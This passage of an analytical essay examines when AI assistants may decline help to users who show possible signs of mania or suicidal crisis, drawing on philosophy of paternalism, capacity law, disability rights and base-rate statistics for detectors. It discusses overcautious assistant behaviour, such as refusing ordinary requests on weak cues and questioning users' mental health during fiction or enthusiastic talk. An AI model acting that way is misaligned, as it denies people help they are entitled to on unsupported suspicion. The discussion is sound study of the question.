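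Finally, the harm has to be grave, and withholding help has to make it less likely. The harm from a foolish trip to Iceland may not be grave enough. Suicide is grave enough, but there still has to be evidence that withholding help makes it less likely.

Suicidal crisis is still the best case for the argument. Feinberg says that others must always presume a wish to die is involuntary until someone shows otherwise, which he accepts is sometimes possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* adds a reason based on consent. We all know that we could become depressed, so we might all agree in advance to short interventions to find out whether we are depressed and try to treat it. That agreement would cover an assistant that withholds one dangerous fact for a night and asks the person what is going on, but not obviously one that treats them as suicidal for a year.

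Arneson would go further. He considers an absolute ban on stopping people for their own good fanatical, because stopping someone may limit their freedom only slightly while protecting something very important. Someone who agreed with him could refuse to give directions to a rope shop even to a person who had thought carefully about dying, since the refusal would be a small restriction and might prevent a death. But this argument doesn't depend on impaired judgement, so it can't explain why an assistant should look for signs of mania or psychosis. The assistant would only need to estimate how likely and how bad the harm is.

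### How doctors and courts assess capacity

In medicine and law, a more practical version of Feinberg's question is whether a person has decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time.

*A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* lists four abilities needed to consent to treatment, which the American researchers Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described in 1995. The person must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate their situation and its likely consequences, and reason about the options. Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. A person who can accurately repeat that a drug damages the liver has understood the information, but they appreciate it only if they accept that it applies to their own liver.

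The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a similar test in England and Wales, which the psychiatrist Talukdar explains in *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity* (2021). Assessors must start by presuming that the person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't. Neither an unwise decision nor a diagnosis proves incapacity by itself. To lack capacity, the person must be unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the information, or to communicate a decision, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The assessor must think incapacity is more likely than not.

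A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. Someone who is unable to decide about surgery in the morning may still be able to choose lunch, and may be able to decide about the surgery a month later. When someone lacks capacity, anyone deciding for them must act in their best interests, take account of their past and present wishes, and consider whether a less restrictive option would do.

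A company that applied these standards to its assistant would have to drop any rule triggered by a disclosure alone. The Act doesn't regulate chatbots, and an assistant that declines to search for flights isn't making a decision on anyone's behalf. But the Act is still a useful model because it is designed to protect people without taking away their choices on a hunch.

### How much of the test an assistant could manage

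An assistant can do some of this quite well. A user who types a request has communicated a choice. The assistant can explain the risks plainly, ask the user to put them in their own words, and ask what other options they have considered. It can also list the choices side by side and offer to return to them the next day. These are the practicable steps that the Act requires before anyone concludes that a person can't decide.

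Appreciation is much harder to judge, and people in acute episodes often lose it. According to Gergel and Owen, incapacity in mania is strongly associated with a loss of appreciation and of insight into being ill. Patients on general medical wards more often have trouble with cognitive abilities. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, describes a similar problem with appreciation in some depressed patients, who understand the medical facts but don't apply them to themselves. A manic user might therefore write an excellent paragraph on why most start-ups fail and still be certain that their own can't. A language model that treats fluency as a sign of sound judgement will misjudge such people.

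Formal interviews test appreciation in two main ways, according to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of the available instruments. Some check whether the person acknowledges their illness and the possible treatments, and others check whether they can foresee the consequences of a decision. An assistant can't use the first method because it doesn't know whether there is an illness to acknowledge. It can try the second by asking how the user would pay the rent if the company failed. But without an examination or medical history, it can't show that an impairment explains a strange answer.

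Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. These patients were ill enough to be hospitalized, and they were deciding about treatment for an illness that many of them didn't believe they had. The figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to people who sound elated to a chatbot and are deciding about money. In 2025, *Financial Capacity Assessment in Female Euthymic Bipolar Patients* noted in its introduction that the field still had no empirical data on how mood affects measured financial capacity in bipolar disorder.

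Assessing someone without telling them is itself a problem. Talukdar treats decision-making ability as private and argues that a hidden assessment can breach both privacy and trust. English case law directs doctors to tell patients about the assessment. Talukdar would let doctors keep quiet in some cases, with safeguards, because an explanation can damage the relationship with the patient. A chatbot that asks friendly questions in order to grade the answers makes the same kind of hidden assessment without any of the safeguards, when it could simply explain why it is asking.

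### The objection from disability rights

All of this assumes that a person's choices may be limited if they fail a test of mental capacity. *General comment No. 1* (2014), from the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, rejects that assumption. Article 12 of the convention gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which includes the power to sign contracts and control their own money. The comment concludes that neither perceived nor actual deficits in mental capacity can justify taking legal capacity away.

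The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities condemns three common grounds for taking away a person's right to make a decision: their diagnosis, the bad consequences of the decision, and weaknesses in how they decide. The Mental Capacity Act rules out relying on the first two alone but uses the third. The committee considers that approach flawed because authorities apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because it presumes that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of a human mind. It says states should instead support people in making their own decisions, even in a crisis, and it defends "the right to take risks and make mistakes". Where nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their supposed best interests.

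A chatbot that refuses to find flights doesn't remove the user's legal capacity, because the user can still buy a ticket. But the committee's doubt about judging another person's mental state applies more strongly to a program that sees only text than to a psychiatrist who has spent an hour with the patient. The committee also wants states to stop private actors from interfering with these rights. It has not softened its position since 2014, and International Disability Alliance (2025) reports that it cited the same comment in its recommendations to Kiribati.

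De Sabbata notes in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* (2020) that many psychiatrists reacted with scepticism and sometimes hostility. They mainly reply that severe illness can take over a person's decisions, and that respecting whatever the person says during an episode may go against what they want the rest of the time.

For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues asked people with the condition whether a statement they wrote while well should stand even if they disagree with it during an episode. Of 932 respondents, 719 said yes. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents. Of the 463 who supported the idea, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Of the 65 who opposed it, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

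These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that judgements of impaired capacity always violate the rights of the people concerned, because many of those people make the same judgement about themselves. However, only 5.61% of the charity mailing list responded, and those who did were mostly white British and well educated. They were also endorsing limits that they would write themselves, for treatment by clinicians, and none of them agreed to let a software company decide when they were unwell. The psychiatrists are probably right that impairment is real. The committee is right to doubt that a stranger can recognise it fairly, and an assistant knows much less about the person than a doctor does.

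One way to respect both points is to write rules that apply regardless of disability. A speaker in *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making*, the report of a panel event, calls for laws of this kind. For example, an assistant could ask every user who wants to transfer most of their savings to confirm the next day. The rule would slow down many people who were well, but nobody would have to prove they were sane to move their own money.

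### Whether declining to help is a kind of coercion

Mill and Feinberg were mostly concerned with the state, which can fine people and lock them up. Feinberg limited his strictest arguments to the criminal law. Arneson points out that Feinberg accepted a tax meant to discourage smoking and apparently never settled how far private individuals may act on paternalistic reasons. An assistant that declines a request has no coercive power over the user, who can still use a search engine.

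The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, by act or omission, without their consent and only because one believes it will be good for them. It is not always clear what counts as interference. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a wife hides her sleeping pills from her husband, who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but because the pills are hers, it is unclear whether she has limited his freedom. A company that withholds its own product can likewise argue that it has not limited the user's freedom.

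Withholding help is harder to defend if the user doesn't know it has been withheld. The encyclopedia counts lying to a person and withholding information they have a right to as clear cases of interference. Presenting an incomplete answer as complete is close to both.

A friend who refuses to help you resign knows you, and you have other friends. A company's rule looks more like legislation, also because it may apply to a billion people. If the rule wrongly denied something important to one in ten thousand of them in a year, it would affect 100,000 people, and competitors with similar legal advice might well adopt the same rule. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) that chatbots that routinely avoid people in crisis may harm users who have no other support, and could damage mental health across a whole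 population. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells such a chatbot, and nobody has yet measured the risk they describe. They are also concerned with emotional support, which an assistant can offer while declining a particular request.

The friend can also phone the next morning. Soft paternalism allows a brief interference partly so that someone can find out what is going on. An assistant can do that by asking a question, but if it only refuses, it interferes without making the inquiry that was supposed to justify it.

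Defenders of refusal often say that the user can easily get the same thing elsewhere. If so, the refusal does the user little wrong, but it probably does them little good either. It could still help if it actually delays the user and the danger passes quickly enough. A company can't consistently tell users who complain that a refusal is trivial and tell regulators that it saves lives.

Declining to help therefore needs some justification, though less than restraining someone does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. The justification should be stronger when the user depends heavily on the assistant, the company hides the refusal, or the answer is hard to find elsewhere.

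### A resignation and a transfer

Suppose a user named Ruth, a 40-year-old accountant, once told her assistant that she has bipolar disorder. At three in the morning, she writes that she has hardly slept since Sunday and has never thought so clearly. She asks for a resignation letter to send at nine and for help moving her £60,000 savings into a friend's start-up before then.

If Ruth had mentioned only the diagnosis, then under almost every view here the assistant should help her as it would anyone else, with the usual remarks about risk. People often leave good jobs for start-ups, so the plan itself doesn't suggest impairment the way the axe does. Her lack of sleep, her elation and the nine o'clock deadline make it worrying.

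Mill would warn Ruth and then let her decide, unless she were too excited to reflect. Feinberg would want to know more, because he judges a risk by five things: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to get what they want, how much they value it, and whether they could get it more safely. The assistant can't tell Ruth how much an adventure is worth to her, but it can ask whether the friend would take the money next week, or a quarter of it now. If nothing is lost by waiting and she still can't bear to wait, a soft paternalist has a better reason to think the choice isn't fully hers.

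Her answers also help the assistant tell her mistakes from her values. If she says the company can't fail, she is wrong about a fact, and the assistant should say so. If she says she would rather be broke at 45 than still doing audits, she may be expressing a considered view of her life, even at three in the morning.

Under the Mental Capacity Act, the assistant would presume that she can make the decision and would help her make it. It couldn't judge her incapable just because the investment is unwise. It might ask how she would live if she lost the money. A good answer would be reassuring but not conclusive, because people with mania can often describe a risk without feeling that it applies to them.

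The UN committee would have the assistant explain the user's options, offer to help her contact someone she trusts, and then do what she asks. Arneson's argument supports delay even if she is thinking clearly, as long as the delay would do her little harm and might save most of what she owns.

These views differ more over the money than over the letter. Drafting the letter is harmless, and Ruth can leave it unsent, so the assistant can write it and suggest that she reread it after some sleep. The transfer may be irreversible. If the assistant can only explain how transfers work, withholding the explanation would achieve almost nothing, since her bank explains it too. If the assistant would move the money from her account itself, a soft paternalist can reasonably have it decline for the night, tell her so, and offer to go through the plan again the next day. The committee would still object,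 though its objection would be much weaker if Ruth had asked for the delay herself.

### Instructions a user sets while well

In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, is a document in which a person who is well asks to be treated during a future episode of illness, even if they refuse treatment during that episode. The name refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses) has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

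Gergel and Owen describe a 48-year-old man, P, who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. When well, he wants doctors to step in earlier, and he has listed his warning signs, which include fast speech, irritability, travelling and talking about philosophical questions. The user who wanted to fly to Iceland in pursuit of universal truths would match two items on P's list. P knows from long experience of his illness that these are warning signs for him, but a stranger might do the same things when well.

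In the model that Gergel and Owen propose, clinicians respond to the signs by first offering treatment. If the patient refuses, they assess his capacity, drawing on what he has written. They can compel him only if he lacks capacity, and he can cancel the document whenever he has it. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 and was updated in 2020. Gergel and Owen criticise the original Dutch approach for relying on signs without a fresh assessment. In one example, a woman could be detained for six weeks if she showed any two of eight signs, which included buying presents and inviting people to dinner.

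England and Wales have chosen a weaker measure, the advance choice document. The Mental Health Act 2025 defines this, under the heading *Help and information for patients*, as a written statement of what a person wants if they later lack capacity while facing psychiatric admission or treatment. Clinicians will have to consider it, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). In mid-2026 the government had not given a date for bringing these provisions into force, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*.

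An assistant could offer a much simpler version. Ruth, while well, might write: "If I ask you to move more than £1,000 between midnight and six, make me wait two days and remind me to call my sister." The assistant could follow this rule by checking the time and the amount, without diagnosing her. A soft paternalist can accept the rule because Ruth chose it voluntarily. The UN committee also supports advance planning, as long as the person decides when the plan takes effect and nobody has to find them incapable first. Ruth could also leave an instruction asking for less caution, for example by explaining that she always writes fast and sleeps badly before a deadline, but under OpenAI's root-level rule on mania, she can't be sure the assistant would honour it.

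The difficult part is deciding when Ruth can cancel the instruction. It protects her very little if she can delete it at three in the morning, but if she can never delete it, she has permanently given up some of her future freedom, which is why Mill would not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery. Gergel and Owen rely on a capacity assessment to decide whether a cancellation counts, and an assistant can't carry one out. It could instead delay the cancellation by, say, a week. A manic episode might last longer than that, though a month would be a long wait if Ruth were well and had changed her mind. She should choose the period herself, and the instruction should expire unless she renews it.

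Relatives might press someone into writing such an instruction, and a determined user can switch to a different app. The instruction also does not help people who have no reason to expect an episode. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness before his long conversations with chatbots, probably would not have thought to write one.

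## How reliably a state of mind can be read from text

Ruth's rule about late-night transfers depends only on the time and the amount of money. A rule that depends on signs of mania or suicidal crisis requires a way to detect those signs in text, and its mistakes affect people who never agreed to it. The number of mistakes depends on how accurate the detector is and how rare the condition is among the people it scans.

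### How rare the signs are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week (70,000 per hundred million) and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of weekly users (150,000 per hundred million) write something that explicitly indicates a possible suicide plan or intention, and 0.05% of messages state or hint at suicidal thoughts. The two groups of users overlap. OpenAI's May 2026 posts on the subject don't update these estimates.

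OpenAI warns that its numbers may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when cases are this rare. It also acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but the post gives no error rates. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would report a rate of 0.1%, higher than OpenAI's estimate, even in a population with no mania or psychosis. So either OpenAI's system is much more accurate than that, or the company corrected its counts in some way. The estimate also leaves out anyone who is unwell but writes nothing unusual. It is best read as the share of users whose messages look worrying, which could be quite different from the share who are psychotic or manic.

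### What rarity does to a good detector

Suppose that among a million weekly users, the base rate of psychosis or mania, meaning the share of people who have either condition, is 0.07%, or 700 people. Suppose also that a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who are unwell, and 99% specificity, meaning that it doesn't flag 99% of the people who aren't. It flags 630 of the 700 and misses 70. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, which is 9,993 people. Only about 6% of its 10,623 flags are correct, a share that statisticians call the positive predictive value.

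Improving the sensitivity hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 700, only 6.5% of its flags would be right. Specificity matters much more. At 99.9% specificity, the detector wrongly flags 999 people, and still only about 39% of its flags are right. Overall accuracy is useless here, since a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.93% accurate.

These sums assume one judgement per person per week. An assistant that checks every message has many more chances to be wrong about the same person. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and someone sends a hundred harmless messages in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. That assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. False alarms may be concentrated on people such as horror novelists, whose work could set off the detector every day, while others are never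 flagged.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on real users' conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The detector is a language model that reads each conversation four times and flags it if it finds possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm in at least three of those readings. Clinicians who didn't know which conversations it had flagged read 600 chosen at random and found such content in six. The detector had flagged all six and five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% and 55% of its flags were correct.

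That is a good result, but six cases are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely, and it could be as low as 54%. The result also depends heavily on the setting. People come to Ash to talk about their mental health, so about 1% of conversations contained what the detector was meant to find. If the base rate were 0.15% and the error rates stayed the same, only about 15% of the flags would be correct. A general assistant also receives more short stories, school essays and song lyrics than Ash does, so the detector's specificity could well be lower there.

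The usual remedy for a low positive predictive value is a second, more careful check. For this reason, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians check the cases their detector flagged. OpenAI also has people review Trusted Contact alerts, and aims to do so within an hour. Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". An assistant deciding whether to answer a question about rope has a few seconds and no reviewer, so it has to rely on the first flag unless it asks the user a question.

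### Why the request matters as well as the cue

So far the detector has considered only the person. An assistant also knows what the person is asking for, and some requests have a dangerous purpose behind them far more often than others. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence. It needs the odds of a dangerous purpose before the cue, and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among people with that purpose than among everyone else who asks:

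odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 2,000 people who ask where to buy rope want it to harm themselves, and that they are 50 times as likely as the others to mention a lost job and unpaid rent. Among people who mention these troubles, the odds of that purpose are then 50 to 1,999, a probability of about 2.4%. The ratio of 50 is generous, since if half of the people at risk mentioned such troubles, only one in a hundred of the others could. Even so, about 40 of every 41 people who received OpenAI's approved reply would have wanted the rope for something else.

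The table shows how the result changes with the request and the strength of the cue. All the starting figures are invented.

| Request | Dangerous purpose before any cue | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 50 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An everyday household question | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Where to buy rope | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 33% |
| A question with few ordinary uses | 1 in 20 | 34% | 72% | 98% |

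A cue with a likelihood ratio of 50 makes a dangerous purpose likely in the bottom row but leaves it very unlikely in the top row. So if the assistant becomes more restrictive about everything once a cue appears, most of the answers it withholds will be harmless. A user's indirect statement that everyone would be better off without them is much stronger evidence than a mention of unpaid rent, and belongs nearer the right-hand column.

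A 2.4% chance that someone is planning suicide is high enough that most doctors would want to ask about it. Asking also provides more evidence, even if some people lie. Suppose nine in ten ordinary users give an innocent explanation, such as moving a mattress, and three in ten people at risk invent a similar one. An innocent explanation then divides the odds by three, which lowers the probability from 2.4% to 0.8%. If someone answers that they don't want to talk about it, the probability rises.

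An assistant can easily count the same evidence twice. People who lose their jobs often fall behind on rent, so once the assistant knows about the job loss, the overdue rent adds little evidence. If it gives each fact a likelihood ratio of 10 and multiplies them, the combined ratio is 100, and the estimated probability that the user making the rope request is at risk is nearly 5%. If the two facts together are only 12 times as common among people at risk as among others, the correct probability is 0.6%.

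The would-be traveller to Iceland has about a 26% chance of being psychotic or manic, if we start with OpenAI's 0.07% and suppose that two sleepless nights, high spirits and talk of universal truths are together 500 times as common in people in those states. New parents and shift workers miss sleep too, but they are seldom in high spirits about it. On these made-up but not unreasonable numbers, the evidence of illness in the Iceland message is much stronger than the evidence of suicidal intent in the rope message, while the harm that an answer could do is much smaller, so a single threshold for both would be hard to defend.

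### Recognising a state and predicting an act

Someone can think about suicide and never attempt it, so correctly detecting suicidal thoughts is not the same as predicting a death. Policies often treat a flag for suicidal thoughts as a prediction of death anyway. Researchers have spent decades trying to predict suicide, mostly from interviews and medical records.

Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, combined 365 studies from 50 years, which gave 3,428 estimates of how well a factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome. No broad category of risk factor did much better than the rest, and the results had not improved over the 50 years. But the average study lasted nearly ten years, and few looked at several factors together, so the findings provide little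 evidence about whether a message can predict what its writer will do the same night.

Statistical models that combine many factors can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about nearly everyone they flag. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, covering 64 models and more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy score of at least 0.80, but when they flagged someone as likely to die by suicide, most were right 1% of the time or less. Suicide is so rare that even a model that ranks people well by risk mostly flags people who will not die by suicide.

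Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found much the same with newer methods. They analysed 53 studies with 35 million records. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 6.5 to 9.9. They then calculated how often a tool with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be right when it flagged someone. It would be right 0.1% of the time for suicide in the general population over a year, 17% for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same group. These percentages differ only because the base rates differ. The likelihood ratio of 50 in the rope example is at least five times as high as the pooled figures, although some individual algorithms exceeded it.

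Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed, without first sorting them into high and low risk.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are less pessimistic. Their review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, examined 167 models and found that researchers had tested only 8% of them on new patients. Nearly all the studies were at high risk of bias. But five models performed well on new patients, and the reviewers blame much of the field's poor record on bad methods rather than on the task being impossible. They also point out that clinicians who don't use a model still have to judge risk. Clinicians aren't very good at this. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' own assessments scored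 0.67 for attempts in the next month and 0.60 for the next six months, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The disagreement is partly about what happens after someone is flagged. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model based on health records. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths, but only 0.26% of patients with those scores died by suicide within 90 days, or about one in 385. If the response is a friendly phone call, making 385 calls to reach one person who would otherwise die and about 20 who would attempt suicide may be an excellent use of a nurse's time. The same model looks much worse if the response takes something useful away from all 385 people. Likewise, a chatbot can offer support on weak evidence but needs stronger evidence to withhold an answer.

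None of this research shows how well an assistant could forecast a crisis over the next few hours from a live conversation. The assistant sees things that no medical record contains, such as what the person is writing at that moment. But it usually doesn't know about any past self-harm or suicide attempts, which *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) calls the strongest predictor.

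### How well language models recognise these states

Recognising someone's current state of mind should be easier than predicting what they will do. Ash's detector suggests that language models can recognise suicide or self-harm risk when people write about it fairly plainly. The evidence on delusions is harder to interpret.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The 391,562 messages were too many to read closely, so the researchers had a Gemini model label each one using 28 descriptions of what users and chatbots do. The model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. On a sample of 560 messages that people also labelled, the model's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.566, where 0 means no agreement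 beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers' agreement with one another, on a similar measure, was 0.613.

So the model did about as well as another human reader would have, but the human readers often disagreed. More training won't easily fix that, because the text offers no firmer standard to train on. The study also can't show how often the labels would be wrong for ordinary users, because all 19 people had reported harm and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions. Moore and colleagues say they built the tool to describe such conversations, not to detect them among others.

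Studies of suicide risk also have limits. The classifier in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) learned from Reddit posts supplied by a competition, with only eight examples of the rarest of its 24 risk factors. No psychiatrist has assessed the people who write such posts, so a classifier learns how a post looks to whoever labelled it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) avoided that problem by having language models play ten invented users in 90 conversations, which clinicians then rated. The researchers fixed each user's level of risk and openness about it, so they knew the right answers. But real people in crisis often aren't agreeable, and Stamatis and colleagues warn that simulated users tend to be unrealistically so.

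Morrin describes an automated audit called SIM-VAIL, whose 30 scenarios include manic users. These users are also simulated, and the audit scores how a chatbot behaves over at most ten turns. It therefore doesn't measure the share of elated, sleepless users who are manic, which is the number OpenAI's Iceland rule depends on.

### Where false alarms come from

Many people write about suicide or psychosis without experiencing either. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* lists quotation, sarcasm, fiction and talk about another person as things that can mislead a classifier. A crime novelist, a nurse writing up a shift, a student writing about Sylvia Plath and a father worried about his son will all use alarming words, often more of them than someone in crisis would. An assistant can't verify that a user is a nurse, and some people in crisis will present their own thoughts as a character's. But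 most people who say they are nurses are telling the truth, so the statement should lower the assistant's suspicion without removing it.

Religious and cultural beliefs are also hard to judge, because the clinical definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that others in the person's culture or religion share, and the assistant often doesn't know what those are. A Pentecostal Christian who writes that God spoke to them last night may be describing something ordinary in their church, but the same sentence could come from someone whose congregation has become worried about them. A psychiatrist would talk to the family, while the assistant has only the sentence and perhaps whatever the user adds when it asks. Morrin also mentions people who report a "spiritual awakening" after long conversations with chatbots. Psychiatrists don't recognise these experiences as illness, though they can be profoundly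 destabilising.

Some claims that sound delusional are true. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, the wife of Richard Nixon's former attorney general, told reporters that the president's men were involved in illegal activities and that a security guard had held her in a hotel room to stop her talking. Many people dismissed her as a drunk or a fantasist until the Watergate investigations confirmed much of her story. Psychologists now call it the Martha Mitchell effect when a clinician mistakes a true but improbable story for a delusion. A woman who writes that her ex-husband knows everything she says may have a tracking app on her phone. If she does, a kind reply about how people find patterns in coincidences would be dangerous for her.

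A person's writing style can also mislead a detector. Many autistic people have intense, narrow interests and describe them at length and in detail, which can look like fixation or the rapid, crowded speech of mania. Someone writing in a second language may choose words that are stronger or vaguer than they intend, translate an idiom that sounds alarming in English, or lose the thread of a long sentence because of its grammar. The evidence on multilingual users is thin, since Moore and colleagues excluded non-English logs and Saltz and Leibowicz concentrate on English. Neither group should be exempt from concern, though. Autistic people die by suicide more often than other people do, so a detector trained to ignore them would make a worse mistake than one that sometimes misread their style.

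Several of these problems appeared together in 2025, when Anthropic began adding automatic reminders to long conversations with Claude. The reminders included an instruction to watch for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality. Users complained that Claude then treated ordinary talk as a sign of illness and questioned their mental health during fiction, philosophy or enthusiastic discussion of a project.

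Complaints can't show how often this happened, because satisfied users rarely post about it and a person who was becoming manic might complain just as loudly. But the design would produce false alarms even in a very good model. Length triggered the reminders, and most long conversations are long because someone is writing a book or fixing a program. An instruction to look for psychosis also makes a model more likely to treat an ambiguous remark as a sign of it, and the model received that instruction repeatedly in the same conversation.

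### People who give no sign

Morrin writes that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while people whose thoughts are disorganised may be no danger to anyone. A detector that relies on alarming language misses the first group and wrongly flags the second.

Some people deliberately hide what they feel. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, many avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts because they fear that someone will send the police or force them into hospital. Others express their feelings indirectly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) notes that language models are poor at metaphor and subtext, so they may miss a persecutory belief that the user only hints at. One of Ash's users wrote about self-harm in a private code, and the app's safety classifier, which runs separately from the chatbot, didn't recognise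 it. In the full set of 20,000 conversations, the classifier missed 80 that clinicians later confirmed as involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

Other users have no diagnosis to disclose yet. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the patients at one large medical centre whose doctors linked their psychosis to chatbot use were having their first episode. A system that waited for users to mention a diagnosis would have missed most of these patients.

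Withholding help because of signs of a user's mental state can lead users to hide more, as they learn which remarks lead to a refusal and stop making them. The detector then catches mainly people who are candid or new to the system, and performance figures from conversations before the policy changed no longer apply. The company also loses disclosures, which are more valuable than accuracy, because people have less reason to confide in a chatbot they expect to refuse them. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she was hiding from everyone else.

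### What a long history adds, and what it preserves

A user's message history can correct some of these mistakes. Mania is a change from how a person usually is, so a single excited message at three in the morning is weak evidence of it. Someone who has written that way for two years probably just writes like that, but if a person who normally sends two routine questions a day sends 400 messages in under a week, something has changed. Morrin wants researchers to measure such changes, including whether the user still considers evidence against a belief.

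OpenAI reports that better use of earlier context raised ChatGPT's rate of safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Safety summaries, which give the model short notes about worrying moments in earlier chats, raised the rates by 39% and 52%, respectively, on ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI ran these tests itself on deliberately difficult cases and doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

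In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a trivial error, or that most are perfect and a minority are badly wrong, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone with a wrong note. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but most of those users presumably had no mistaken note.

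A wrong note is worse than a wrong reply because the system uses it again. Suppose the system writes a note recording possible suicidal intent in the person who asked about rope, on evidence that justified a probability of 2.4%. A week later the person mentions the unpaid rent again and asks about something else that could be dangerous. If the system starts from 2.4% and applies the likelihood ratio of 50 a second time, it gets 56%, even though nothing new has happened and it has counted the same unpaid rent twice. If that conversation produces another note, the third conversation will start from 56%.

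An assistant's memory can also preserve the user's mistakes. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that it can support a delusion from one conversation to the next, since an assistant that remembers a user's belief in a special mission may bring it up the next day. They also point out that people can move towards a suicidal crisis and back again within a single conversation, so a saved note may describe someone at their worst and remain after they have improved. A note that gives the user's own words and the date, rather than only the word "suicidal", at least lets a later model or the user reconsider what they meant.

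## When the possible victim is someone else

If an assistant misjudges a request about rope or flights, the person who suffers is usually the user, whom the rule is meant to protect. But a request for a former partner's new address can endanger the former partner, who takes no part in the conversation, can't agree to the risk, and may never learn that anyone asked.

Mill's argument for leaving people alone covers only conduct that affects nobody else, so it gives the user much less protection here. An assistant can refuse to give a stalker the victim's address without showing that the stalker's judgement is impaired, because a calm and fully competent stalker has no better claim to it than a delusional one. A soft paternalist needs impairment to justify interfering at all, but here impairment is only evidence about what the user might do. It should affect the assistant's answer only if it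 makes harm to the other person noticeably more likely.

An assistant should still consider the other people who ask, such as those looking for a former partner to serve court papers, return belongings, arrange to see their children, or find out whether a violent ex has moved nearby.

### What a cue adds to the request itself

An assistant should refuse requests for things with no ordinary use, such as a nerve agent recipe, whatever the user's state of mind. Secretly tracking another adult's phone wrongs that adult no matter who does it, so an assistant can decline to help with that and still help anyone find their own lost phone.

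If a user says they want an address so they can punish a woman for leaving, the assistant already has a reason to refuse. Learning that the user also has bipolar disorder or hasn't slept might change how the assistant speaks to them, but it doesn't add another reason to refuse.

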